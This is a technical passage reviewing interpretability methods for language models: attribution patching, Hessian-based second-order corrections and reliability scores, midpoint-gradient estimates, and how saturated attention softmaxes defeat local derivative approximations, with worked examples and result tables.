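The same formulas apply to heads and MLP layers if $t_i$ moves a whole activation vector along its patch direction. The pair term for two heads is then the sum of the terms for all pairs of activation entries, one from each head. Janizek and colleagues do the same for words, summing over the entries of each word's embedding. The contrasting prompt serves as the baseline, which makes that choice less arbitrary when the two prompts differ in one chosen respect. But swapping the roles of the prompts changes the pair terms, even when it leaves the exact interaction unchanged, as it did for the cubic function.

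A larger difference is that components feed one another. In the linear model $y = u + w$, where $w$ copies $u$ and both move from 1 to 0, the terms depend on how a patch to $w$ works:

| | Overwriting | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair term | 1/4 | 0 |
| Self-term of $u$ | −7/4 | −2 |
| Self-term of $w$ | −3/4 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | −3 |

Completeness holds in both columns, meaning that the terms in each sum to the joint effect under that column's convention. Only the overwriting total equals the actual difference between the two prompts. Under overwriting, the pair terms and the exact interaction are nonzero even though the model is linear.

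A third option is to interpolate only the model's input and let every component recompute. Sarpong and Commey describe *conductance*, a first-order method of this kind. It scores a hidden neuron by how much of the output's change flows through it. The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the output's total change if everything passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the heads, so the scores of one layer's heads don't add up to the total. Adding up the scores of several layers counts the same change repeatedly. In the linear model, the scores are −2 for $u$ and −1 for $w$, which add up to −3, although the output changes by −2.

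MacLeod and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the network as a tree. Each component gets a separate copy for every path that uses it, so the components become inputs to one larger function and none feeds into another. The number of copies grows quickly with depth.

Components in the same layer avoid it without copies, because none takes another's output as input. Janizek and colleagues come closest to this setting in their drug experiment. Their network compresses 15,377 gene measurements into 1,077 values, one for each biological pathway. They treated this layer as the input and calculated interactions among the pathway values and the drug indicators, so the interactions describe only the layers above it.

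The path also needs more care inside a network, because a mixture of 40% of one prompt's activations and 60% of another's may be a state that no prompt produces. The derivatives there would then describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Exact patching of a pair also mixes activations from two prompts, but each activation it uses comes from a real run.

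## How well does a second-order term correct attribution patching?

Besides measuring interactions, second derivatives can be used to correct the attribution-patching score of a single component. Zhang and Wang proposed such a correction in June 2026 and tested it on language models with up to nine billion parameters. It uses only the diagonal terms of the Hessian, so it doesn't estimate how components interact.

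### The correction and its steps

Let $F(s)$ be the metric when one component alone has moved a fraction $s$ along its patch direction. Attribution patching returns the slope $F'(0)$, while the exact effect is $F(1)-F(0)$. Zhang and Wang split the difference into two parts:

$$F(1)-F(0)-F'(0) = \tfrac12 F''(0) + \Phi.$$

$F''(0)$ is the component's diagonal term, and computing it takes one Hessian-vector product. Adding half of it to the score leaves an error of $\Phi$, which contains all the higher-order terms.

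In the cubic example, the correction changes the score of $u$ from $-12$ to $-6$. The exact effect is $-7$, so $\Phi$ is $-1$. The corrected scores of both components add up to $-12$, which estimates the sum of their separate effects, $-14$. Patching both together has an effect of $-8$, so making the single scores more accurate would move their total further from the joint effect.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps. Each step starts where the last one ended, with a new gradient and a new HVP:

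$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac1K F'\!\left(\frac kK\right) + \frac{1}{2K^2}F''\!\left(\frac kK\right)\right].$$

The earlier $L_3$ bound applies to each of the $K$ steps, which have length $\|\delta\|/K$, so the total error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter. The error in the cubic example shrinks at exactly this rate, with estimates of $-6$, $-6.75$ and $-6.96$ for one, two and five steps.

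### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also want to know in advance which attribution-patching scores to distrust. Their *reliability score* divides the correction by the score it corrects:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|F''(0)|}{2\,|F'(0)|}.$$

A high $\tilde R$ means the score is unreliable. At $\tilde R = 1$ the correction is as large as the score, so it could cancel the score or double it. The actual relative error, $|F(1)-F(0)-F'(0)|/|F'(0)|$, differs from $\tilde R$ by at most $\alpha\tilde R$, where $\alpha$ is the bound on $\Phi$ divided by $\tfrac12|F''(0)|$. In the cubic example, $\tilde R$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is $\tfrac16$, so the relative error must lie between 0.42 and 0.58, and its actual value is 0.42.

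The score is the middle part of a procedure that they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Compute $\tilde R$ for each component and flag those above a threshold $\tau$.
3. Correct the flagged scores and keep the rest.

The sum of the resulting scores provably differs from the sum of the true single effects by at most $\tau$ times the total size of the unflagged scores, plus the sum of the bounds on $\Phi$ over all components.

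The score was tested as a detector of large errors on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The rank correlation between $\tilde R$ and the true relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose attribution-patching error exceeded 50% (recall), but only 36% of the flagged components had such an error (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all components had an error above 50%, and that about 3% of the unflagged ones did.

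The same threshold flagged far fewer components in a second experiment. In Gemma-2-2B it flagged 19.0%, and correcting them lowered the median error by 30.1%. It flagged 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where correction lowered the error by 23.9%, and only 7.0% in Pythia-410M, where correction lowered it by 10.1%. A researcher would therefore have to calibrate the threshold for each set of components.

A more basic problem with the procedure is that $\tilde R$ contains the diagonal term, so a researcher who has computed $\tilde R$ already has the correction and can add it without further passes. Zhang and Wang report that on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, correcting the components above a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. That 28% can't include an HVP for every component to decide which ones to flag. Flagging saves compute only if the score takes less compute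 than a separate HVP per component, or if the correction takes more compute than one HVP.

### Results by model and task

The experiments on factual completion and Greater-Than replace the token at position 3 with a random one, and the IOI experiments swap the names. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token, which adds the curvature of the final softmax. On 128 neurons in Pythia-410M's last layer, the error after the second-order correction was 9.4% with the raw logit as the metric, 11.8% with the logit difference and 15.4% with the log-probability.

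The paper uses two measures of error, which give very different impressions. The table shows the *median error*, which is the median relative error over all component-prompt pairs, before and after a one-step correction. The last column is the median reduction across prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the errors before and after correction.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | Corrected | Reduction |
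|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% | 74.5% |
| | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 72.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 90.4% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| Neurons before GeLU | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 66.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 55.8% |
| Neurons after GeLU | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
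| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| MLP layer outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68.0% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% | 66.3% |
| | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% | 70.0% |

The *top-5 error* is the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The next table gives it in percent, with a dash where there is no result. "Integrated Gradients" moves one head at a time and averages the slope at 10 points. "Integrated Hessians" and GIM are baselines discussed below.

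| Task and model | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IOI** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 10.15 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 22.22 | 34.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 8.13 | 24.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 10.54 | 25.65 |
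| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | – | 30.56 |
| **Greater-Than** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 37.25 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 28.48 | 39.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | – | 21.17 |
| **Factual completion** | | | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 65.94 | 75.07 |
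| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 35.52 | 63.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 44.41 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | – | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | – | 89.50 |

Zhang and Wang say in their main text that top-5 error for heads fell by 72–90%, but those figures match the reductions in median error. In the typical task, top-5 error fell by about a quarter after one step. Most heads have small effects on any given behaviour, so the median mostly describes heads that a circuit analysis would discard.

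The correction works best on IOI. On Llama-3.1-8B, one step cut the top-5 error from 19.78% to 8.42%, and five steps cut it to 3.54%. On factual completion, even five steps removed only 6–23% of the error. The best one-step result, 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is hard to interpret because, as Zhang and Wang note, the task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens, and Gemma splits them into several.

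On IOI in Pythia-410M, one correction step more than doubled the error, from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are too large for the Taylor series to converge, so a single step overshoots. Three or more steps fixed the overshoot, and five reduced the error to 18.03%, only modestly better than no correction.

The median reductions held up under other kinds of patch. When the researchers set activations to zero or replaced them with activations from unrelated prompts, one step lowered the median error by 78–89% in four of the five model-task combinations they tested with both kinds of patch. In the fifth, Pythia-410M on IOI, it lowered the error by 36–50%. When they swapped the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the mean error fell by 54% on GPT-2 small and 59% on Pythia-410M.

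Better scores changed the ranking of heads only slightly. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, rose by at most 0.015 on any task. The gains were larger near the cut-off for circuit membership. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, 0.765. Attribution patching gave it a score of 0.174 and a rank of 27th, and one step raised these to 0.404 and 12th. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, far above the threshold. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, one step raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to only 72.5%, while five steps raised it to 83.2%.

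### Error that more steps don't remove

With enough steps, both the multi-step correction and Integrated Gradients along one head's patch should converge to the exact effect, because the integral of the slope is the change in the metric. In these results, however, their errors don't go to zero. On the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both methods, the errors are 32–64%, and the two methods' errors differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. Two different approximations of the same integral are unlikely to have nearly the same error by chance, so both have probably converged to something other than the measured effect.

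On IOI in Pythia-410M, Integrated Gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35, which suggests that the error didn't come from using too few points. Zhang and Wang don't explain it. A sharp change between sample points could cause it, although this is less likely with 35 points. It would also arise if the derivatives described a different patch from the one used in the exact run.

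Zhang and Wang present the results on this task as confirming the $1/K^2$ rate. At that rate, five steps would reduce an error of 47.48% to about 2%, but the measured error was 18.03%. The bound may well describe the error from the expansion, but most of the error that remains after five steps comes from something else.

They also report that five steps beat Integrated Gradients with 3.5 times less compute, based on an error of 18.03% against 18.47% for the 35-point version. But the 10-point version, which needs as many backward passes as five steps, had a lower error than both, at 17.26%. At matched compute, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and five steps won by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points on the other two.

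### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They argue that earlier corrections failed because they considered only the nonlinearity at the component itself. For the output of an attention head, the error must come from later layers, because the output passes through no nonlinearity before it enters the residual stream.

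For neurons they tested the claim. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $f$ the GeLU function and $G$ the metric as a function of the neuron's output, so that $M(z) = G(f(z))$. The chain rule gives

$$M''(z) = G'(f(z))\,f''(z) + G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $G'$, the slope of the later layers. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that $M''$ was 2 to 66 times larger than $f''$ across three model families, and that the correlation between them was 0.04. Using $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ as the correction produced errors above 750%.

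That comparison leaves out $G'$, which differs between neurons and depends on the units of the metric. So even if GeLU were the only source of curvature, $M''$ and $f''$ could differ greatly in size and correlate weakly. A fair local correction is $\tfrac12 G'(f(z))f''(z)\delta^2$, and attribution patching already computes $G'$ in its backward pass.

The median errors suggest that GeLU causes most of attribution patching's error for neurons. A neuron's input determines its output, so overwriting either with its value on the contrasting prompt has the same effect. The two attribution-patching scores differ only in whether they linearise GeLU. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. The second-order correction gained little on outputs because little curvature remained to correct. Scoring neurons by their outputs takes no second derivatives and was more accurate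 than applying the HVP correction to their inputs, which left an error of 15.6%.

### Comparisons with other corrections

Zhang and Wang compared their method with two corrections that change how gradients pass through attention. The first, AtP\* by Kramár and colleagues, has no official code, so Zhang and Wang reimplemented it. The second, GIM by Edin and colleagues, removes a term from the softmax's backward pass. The table gives median errors on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M.

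| Method | Attention heads | Neurons before GeLU |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\* | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One-step HVP correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

Both methods target attention, so their small effect on neurons is to be expected. GIM improved the estimate for the median head but made the top-5 error worse on 12 of 13 tasks. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, it also lowered the overlap with the true top five heads from 46.2% to 24.4%. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to score connections for finding circuits, not to estimate the effect of one head.

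The Integrated Hessians baseline needs more care. Zhang and Wang state that the method weights the diagonal term by one quarter instead of the one half that a Taylor correction needs, and they conclude that it under-corrects by design. The complete self-term has no such bias when only one component moves:

$$\Gamma = \int_0^1 (-\ln\tau)\,F'(\tau)\,d\tau + \int_0^1 (-\tau\ln\tau)\,F''(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

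Integrating the second part by parts gives $\int_0^1 (1+\ln\tau)F'(\tau)\,d\tau$. The logarithms cancel in the sum, leaving $\int_0^1 F'(\tau)\,d\tau$, the exact effect. For a quadratic $F$, each of the two integrals contributes a quarter of the diagonal term, for a total of one half.

Adding only the second integral to the ordinary attribution-patching score produces the coefficient of one quarter. In the cubic example, this gives $-12 + 2\tfrac13 = -9\tfrac23$, while the complete self-term gives $-9\tfrac13 + 2\tfrac13 = -7$.

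The results fit that reading. A correction with half the right coefficient should leave an error about halfway between those of attribution patching and the five-step correction. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the halfway point is 10.5% and the reported error is 10.15%. For Pythia-410M on Greater-Than, the figures are 28.6% and 28.48%. In seven of the nine tasks, the baseline's error is within two percentage points of the halfway point. The baseline therefore appears to implement only part of the Integrated Hessians formula, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the full method. With enough sample points, the full method should match Integrated Gradients.

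### What the correction costs

Estimating one component's effect with a separate HVP, or with an integral along the patch, takes more compute than running the exact patch. The table lists the passes per prompt for each method on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. It excludes the run on the contrasting prompt, which every method needs.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
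| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | First-order score |
| Exact patching | 1,025 | 0 | Exact single effect |
| One-step correction, per head | 1 | 1,025 | Score plus half the diagonal term |
| Five-step correction, per head | 4,097 | 9,217 | Close to the exact single effect |
| Integrated Gradients, per head, 10 points | 10,240 | 10,240 | Close to the exact single effect |
| One HVP along all patches | 1 | 2 | Score plus half the row sum |

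Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head, so exact patching, which uses only forward passes, counts as zero. They estimate that per-head Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models, and call their method the only second-order correction that fits a typical research budget. But they measure every error against exact patching, so they also ran exact patching on those models. It takes a tenth as many forward passes as Integrated Gradients.

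Batching could make the correction worthwhile. Zhang and Wang batch it in their appendix with a single global Hessian-vector product, but as shown earlier, this gives each component's row sum instead of its diagonal term.

The accuracy figures almost certainly come from the per-head version. In seven of nine tasks, the five-step error is within 0.8 percentage points of the error of per-head Integrated Gradients, which moves one head alone. A global multi-step version would instead converge to the EAP-IG scores, which include interactions.

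The running times support the same conclusion. Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task for the one-step correction on the larger models. At the speeds that Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured on Qwen3-8B, 50 prompts would take about 1.8 hours with a separate HVP for each of 1,024 heads, about eight minutes with exact patches of every head, and seconds in total with one global HVP per prompt. This comparison is rough because the hardware may differ.

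The paper's circuit experiments show the same split between speed and accuracy. Zhang and Wang used MIB, a benchmark that scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. The five-step correction beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings, all except IOI in Gemma-2-2B. Those results came from scoring each edge in isolation. But the timing for GPT-2 small is 5.8 seconds for 32,491 edges and 100 examples, or less than two microseconds per edge and example, which is only possible with a global computation.

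The paper is still useful as a diagnosis. It shows that on IOI, downstream curvature accounts for much of the error in the scores of important heads, and that large patches need more than one step. A global HVP also gives the right second-order term for the joint effect of patching everything. It could also be used to screen components with little compute before patching the suspicious ones exactly. Kramár and colleagues propose attribution patching for this kind of pre-filtering. Zhang and Wang don't report separate recall and precision for a reliability score built from row sums, so we don't know how many important components such a screen would miss.

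### The gradient at the midpoint

The quadratic error can also be removed without a Hessian. Nanda's attribution patching takes the gradient at the unpatched run, the start of the patch. Taking it halfway along the patch instead cancels the quadratic term, because the start and the end are then equally far from the point of expansion:

$$F(1) - F(0) = F'(\tfrac12) + \tfrac{1}{24}F'''(\tfrac12) + \dots$$

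In an expansion around the midpoint, the second derivative adds the same amount to $F(1)$ and $F(0)$, so it cancels in the difference. The midpoint gradient's leading error is a quarter of that of the one-step HVP correction, whose first omitted term is $\tfrac16F'''(0)$, and equals that of the two-step correction, which takes two HVPs. The table gives each estimate for patching $u$ in the cubic example, where the exact effect is $-7$.

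| Estimate | Gradients | HVPs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| One-step correction | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| Two-step correction | 2 | 2 | −6.75 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 0 | −6.75 |
| Average of gradients at ¼ and ¾ | 2 | 0 | −6.94 |

For the same number of backward passes, averaging gradients at the midpoints of equal segments has a leading error 16 times smaller than that of the multi-step correction. In the table, for example, the one-step correction has an error of 1 and the average of two gradients has an error of 0.0625.

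Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested the midpoint gradient while studying why patching a learned direction within an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. For the comparison, they needed an accurate linear estimate of the effect of patching the whole residual stream at one position.

The first test was at the *readout*, the residual stream after the last layer at the final position, where only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits remain. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, the midpoint estimate's typical error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the true effect, depending on the model. These are errors in the average effect over a task's prompt pairs, so errors of opposite sign on individual prompts can cancel.

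Many of their test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions. At the readout, averaging the ordinary attribution-patching scores over the two directions gives the mean of the slopes at the start and the end of the patch. This average also has no quadratic error. Its leading error is $\tfrac{1}{12}F'''$, twice the size of the midpoint's error and opposite in sign. In 880 of the 882 cases where both errors were nonzero, they had opposite signs. The median ratio of the midpoint's error to the average's error was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5.

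This two-way average doesn't carry over to a single head or position in the middle of the network. The reversed pair runs on the other prompt, so its slope is taken with the other activations changed too. Getting the slope at the true end of the patch requires a run with only that component patched, and that run already gives the exact effect.

The midpoint gradient can still be used inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at thousands of locations (combinations of layer and position) in six models with 124 million to one billion parameters. The median ratio of the midpoint estimate to the exact effect was between 1.01 and 1.03 in each model, and the midpoint estimate was more accurate than the estimate from the gradient at the start in 79–86% of locations. The midpoint estimates were worst in the middle layers, where the median was up to 5–10% too high.

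For a single component, a midpoint gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, so it also takes more compute than the exact patch. Its advantage is that it splits the effect of patching a whole activation among the activation's parts, whereas the exact patch gives only the total. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the patch direction gives shares that nearly add up to that total. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz's expansion, a part's share is its own effect plus half of its interaction with the rest of the activation, up to third-order terms.

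The same holds when every component in the network moves halfway at once. For a quadratic metric, one extra forward and one extra backward pass then give each component its attribution score plus half its row sum, which is exactly what the global HVP computes. In the cubic example, each component's share of the joint effect is $-4$. The joint midpoint gives $-3$, while the global HVP gives 0.

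## Why does saturated attention defeat local derivatives?

A second-order correction works only if the curvature at the start of a patch carries information about the rest of the patch. In an attention head, it often carries almost none, because the softmax that turns scores into attention weights can be *saturated*, meaning that one position holds nearly all the attention. The derivatives of a saturated softmax are close to zero, even though a large change in the scores would move the attention elsewhere.

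### The derivatives of the softmax

For one receiving position, let $z_k$ be the score of position $k$ and $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_l e^{z_l}$ its attention weight. For different positions $j$, $k$ and $l$, the first derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_j} = p_j(1-p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = -p_j p_k,$$

and the second derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial^2 p_j}{\partial z_j^2} = p_j(1-p_j)(1-2p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 p_j}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_k} = -p_jp_k(1-2p_j),$$

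$$\frac{\partial^2 p_j}{\partial z_k^2} = -p_jp_k(1-2p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 p_j}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_l} = 2p_jp_kp_l.$$

Each of these products contains the weights of at least two positions, because $1-p_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. If one position holds $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, every first and second derivative is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in size. For that position, the second derivative is $1-2p_j \approx -1$ times the first, so both vanish at the same rate.

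### A score gap that flips

With two positions, the weight on the first is the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ of the gap $x$ between the two scores. If a patch moves the gap from 10 to −10, the weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of −1.00.

At a gap of 10, the slope is 0.0000454 and the second derivative is −0.0000454. The first-order estimate is $-20 \times 0.0000454$, or about −0.001. The second-order term, half the second derivative times $20^2$, adds −0.009, which brings the estimate to −0.010. The second-order estimate is eleven times as large as the first-order one but still misses 99% of the change.

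| Estimate | Gradients | HVPs | Gaps used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 1 | 0 | 10 | −0.001 |
| One-step second-order | 1 | 1 | 10 | −0.010 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.00 |
| Five-step second-order | 5 | 5 | 10, 6, 2, −2, −6 | −0.860 |
| Average of five gradients | 5 | 0 | 10, 6, 2, −2, −6 | −0.860 |
| Average of ten gradients | 10 | 0 | 9, 7, 5, …, −9 | −0.998 |
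| Exact | – | – | – | −1.000 |

Higher derivatives at the start of the patch don't help. The estimates of orders three to six are −0.07, −0.37, −1.58 and −5.61, so the series overshoots the right answer and then moves further from it. It diverges because the patch has length 20, while the radius of convergence around a gap of 10 is about 10.5.

Using more points improves the estimate. Almost all of the improvement in the five-step estimate comes from the extra gradients, because the second-order terms at gaps of 6 and −6 cancel, as do those at 2 and −2. All five HVPs together change the estimate by only 0.0004. For the same number of backward passes, ten gradients come within 0.3% of the exact change. The midpoint gradient alone, which was very accurate for the cubic function, gives a change five times too large because the sigmoid is much steeper at the midpoint than over most of the patch.

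The reliability score from the previous section, the ratio of the correction to the score it corrects, is 10 in this example and would flag the estimate as unreliable. The ratio stays large even as both derivatives approach zero. It is less dependable in a real network, because a component's slope also includes its effects through other paths, which can be much larger than the slope through a saturated head.

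### Recomputing the softmax exactly

The softmax takes very little compute next to the rest of the network, so there is no need to approximate it. Kramár and colleagues built AtP\* partly on this observation. They treat the queries and keys of each head as components in their own right, and estimate the effect of patching one of them as follows:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and save its queries and keys.
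2. Run the original prompt, save its queries, keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to get $m_k$, the slope of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
3. Recompute the attention weights with the patched query and the original keys, or with the patched key and the original queries.
4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by $m_k$ and add up the products. For a key, include every position that reads it.

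A head's output is a linear function of its attention weights, so step 4 only approximates what happens after the head. In the two-position case, the method recovers the full change of −1.00 in the attention weight. For a key, the method also assumes that the effects at different receiving positions add.

Queries are simple because one recomputed row of attention weights covers one query. A key appears in the rows of all later positions, and recomputing every row for every key would take on the order of $T^3$ operations for a prompt of $T$ tokens. Kramár and colleagues describe a variant that needs only $T^2$. An exact rule shows why such a saving is possible. *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026), which uses the rule to correct attention weights during decoding, proves that changing one score $z_i$ by $\delta$ divides all the other weights in the row by the same number,

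$$r = 1 + p_i(e^\delta - 1),$$

and changes $p_i$ to $p_i e^\delta/r$. Putting this into step 4, with $\bar m = \sum_k p_k m_k$, gives

$$\text{estimate} = p_i\,(m_i - \bar m)\,\frac{e^\delta-1}{r}.$$

Attribution patching gives the estimate $p_i(m_i-\bar m)\,\delta$, so the fix only replaces $\delta$ with $(e^\delta-1)/r$. The average $\bar m$ is the same for every key in the row. In the two-position case, the fix replaces −20 with about −22,000, which makes the estimate 1,100 times larger. Applying it to all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

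Kramár and colleagues care most about false negatives, important components with low scores. An exact patch soon reveals a false positive, but nobody checks a component that ranks near the bottom. Saturation in the original run produces false negatives, while saturation only in the contrasting run produces overestimates. For example, when a gap moves from 0 to 10, the gradient predicts that an attention weight will rise by 2.5, but it actually rises by 0.5.

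They tested the fix on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, they used a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with a contrasting prompt about Beijing and China, and compared the rankings of queries, keys, values and head outputs by estimated and exact effect. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and many of these caused large changes in attention weights. Recomputing the softmax moved most of them up. AtP\*'s other change, GradDrop, deals with cancelling paths and contributed less on this prompt. The fix also helped on 120 IOI prompt pairs.

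These results date from 2024, and there is little later evidence on the fix. The comparison with AtP\* in the previous section covered only heads and neurons, not the queries and keys that the fix targets. The newer remedies below have mainly been compared with gradient methods that lack the fix.

### When the query and the key both change

The fix handles one patched query or key at a time. Patching both changes the score by more than the two separate patches do. With the usual scaling by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector,

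$$\frac{(q+\delta_q)\cdot(k+\delta_k)}{\sqrt d} - \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\delta_q\cdot k + q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k}{\sqrt d}.$$

Patching the query alone gives the first term, and patching the key alone gives the second. The third, $\delta_q\cdot\delta_k/\sqrt d$, appears only when both are patched. The score is bilinear (linear in the query for a fixed key, and vice versa), so its mixed derivative is constant and the third term equals the interaction in the score however large the patches are.

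The softmax then hides it. By the chain rule, the cross term for the attention weight $p$ on that position is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta_q\cdot\delta_k}{\sqrt d} + p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\frac{\delta_q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\,\frac{q\cdot\delta_k}{\sqrt d},$$

and both parts contain the factor $p(1-p)$. Suppose that the contrasting prompt adds a feature to the query and a matching feature to the key, and that neither feature was present before. Then $\delta_q\cdot k$ and $q\cdot\delta_k$ are zero. Let the extra product be 20 and the original gap −10.

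| Patch | Score gap | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −10 | 0.00005 |
| query only | −10 | 0.00005 |
| key only | −10 | 0.00005 |
| both | 10 | 0.99995 |

The interaction in the attention weight is 1.00, but the local cross term is 0.0009. The half-exact estimate is also 0.0009, because fully patching the query does not change the score. A researcher can avoid this problem by extending the AtP\* idea to pairs, computing the score with both patches in place and then recomputing the softmax. This takes one more small calculation per pair and does not require running the later layers.

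The same query-key product also affects a single component that writes to both the query and the key, and the interaction then becomes part of that component's diagonal term. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with single numbers. An input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the drop once through the query and again through the key. The paper's method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), divides the gradient by two at such products.

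Halving is exact only if the patch sets the input to zero. If the input goes from 3 to 2, the score falls by 100. The gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse here. Adding half the diagonal term to the unhalved estimate is exact for both patches, since the score is quadratic in the input. Edin and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of halving, that a component may contribute more to the query than to the key.

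### The score change that moves attention

When a position has a small attention weight $\alpha$, the weight stays small until a patch raises the position's score far enough, then rises sharply. With the other scores fixed, the score has to rise by about $L = \log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for $\alpha = 0.001$, before the position holds half the attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove bounds on either side of this threshold. A rise of at most $L-t$ leaves the weight at no more than $\sigma(-t-\log(1-\alpha))$, which is close to $\sigma(-t)$ for small $\alpha$, and a rise of at least $L+t$ brings it to $\sigma(t)$ or more.

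| Rise in score | Exact weight | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 9.2 | 0.91 | 0.010 |

This threshold can create an interaction between two components even if their contributions to the score simply add. Suppose each raises the score by 5. Either alone brings the weight to 0.13, and together they bring it to 0.96. The interaction is therefore 0.70, but the local cross term is 0.025.

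Tanyel and Ayvaz use the result to explain why patching one learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation. If $a$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation and $\Delta$ is the change between prompts, the whole patch changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$ to first order. The best single direction changes it by $\tfrac12(a\cdot\Delta + \|a\|\|\Delta\|)$, which can exceed $L$ when $a\cdot\Delta$ is zero. Their measurements suggest that attention contributes to this difference. Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess of the learned directions over whole-activation patches, across 18,221 combinations of layer and text region in six models.

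### Positions that carry the same information

Gradients through attention can also vanish when no single position dominates. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and the same value vector. Lowering one score moves its attention to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. In the notation above, they show that the slope of the metric with respect to a score is

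$$p_j\sum_{k\ne j} p_k\,(m_j - m_k).$$

Each term is small if position $k$ has little attention or if its value has the same effect as that of $j$.

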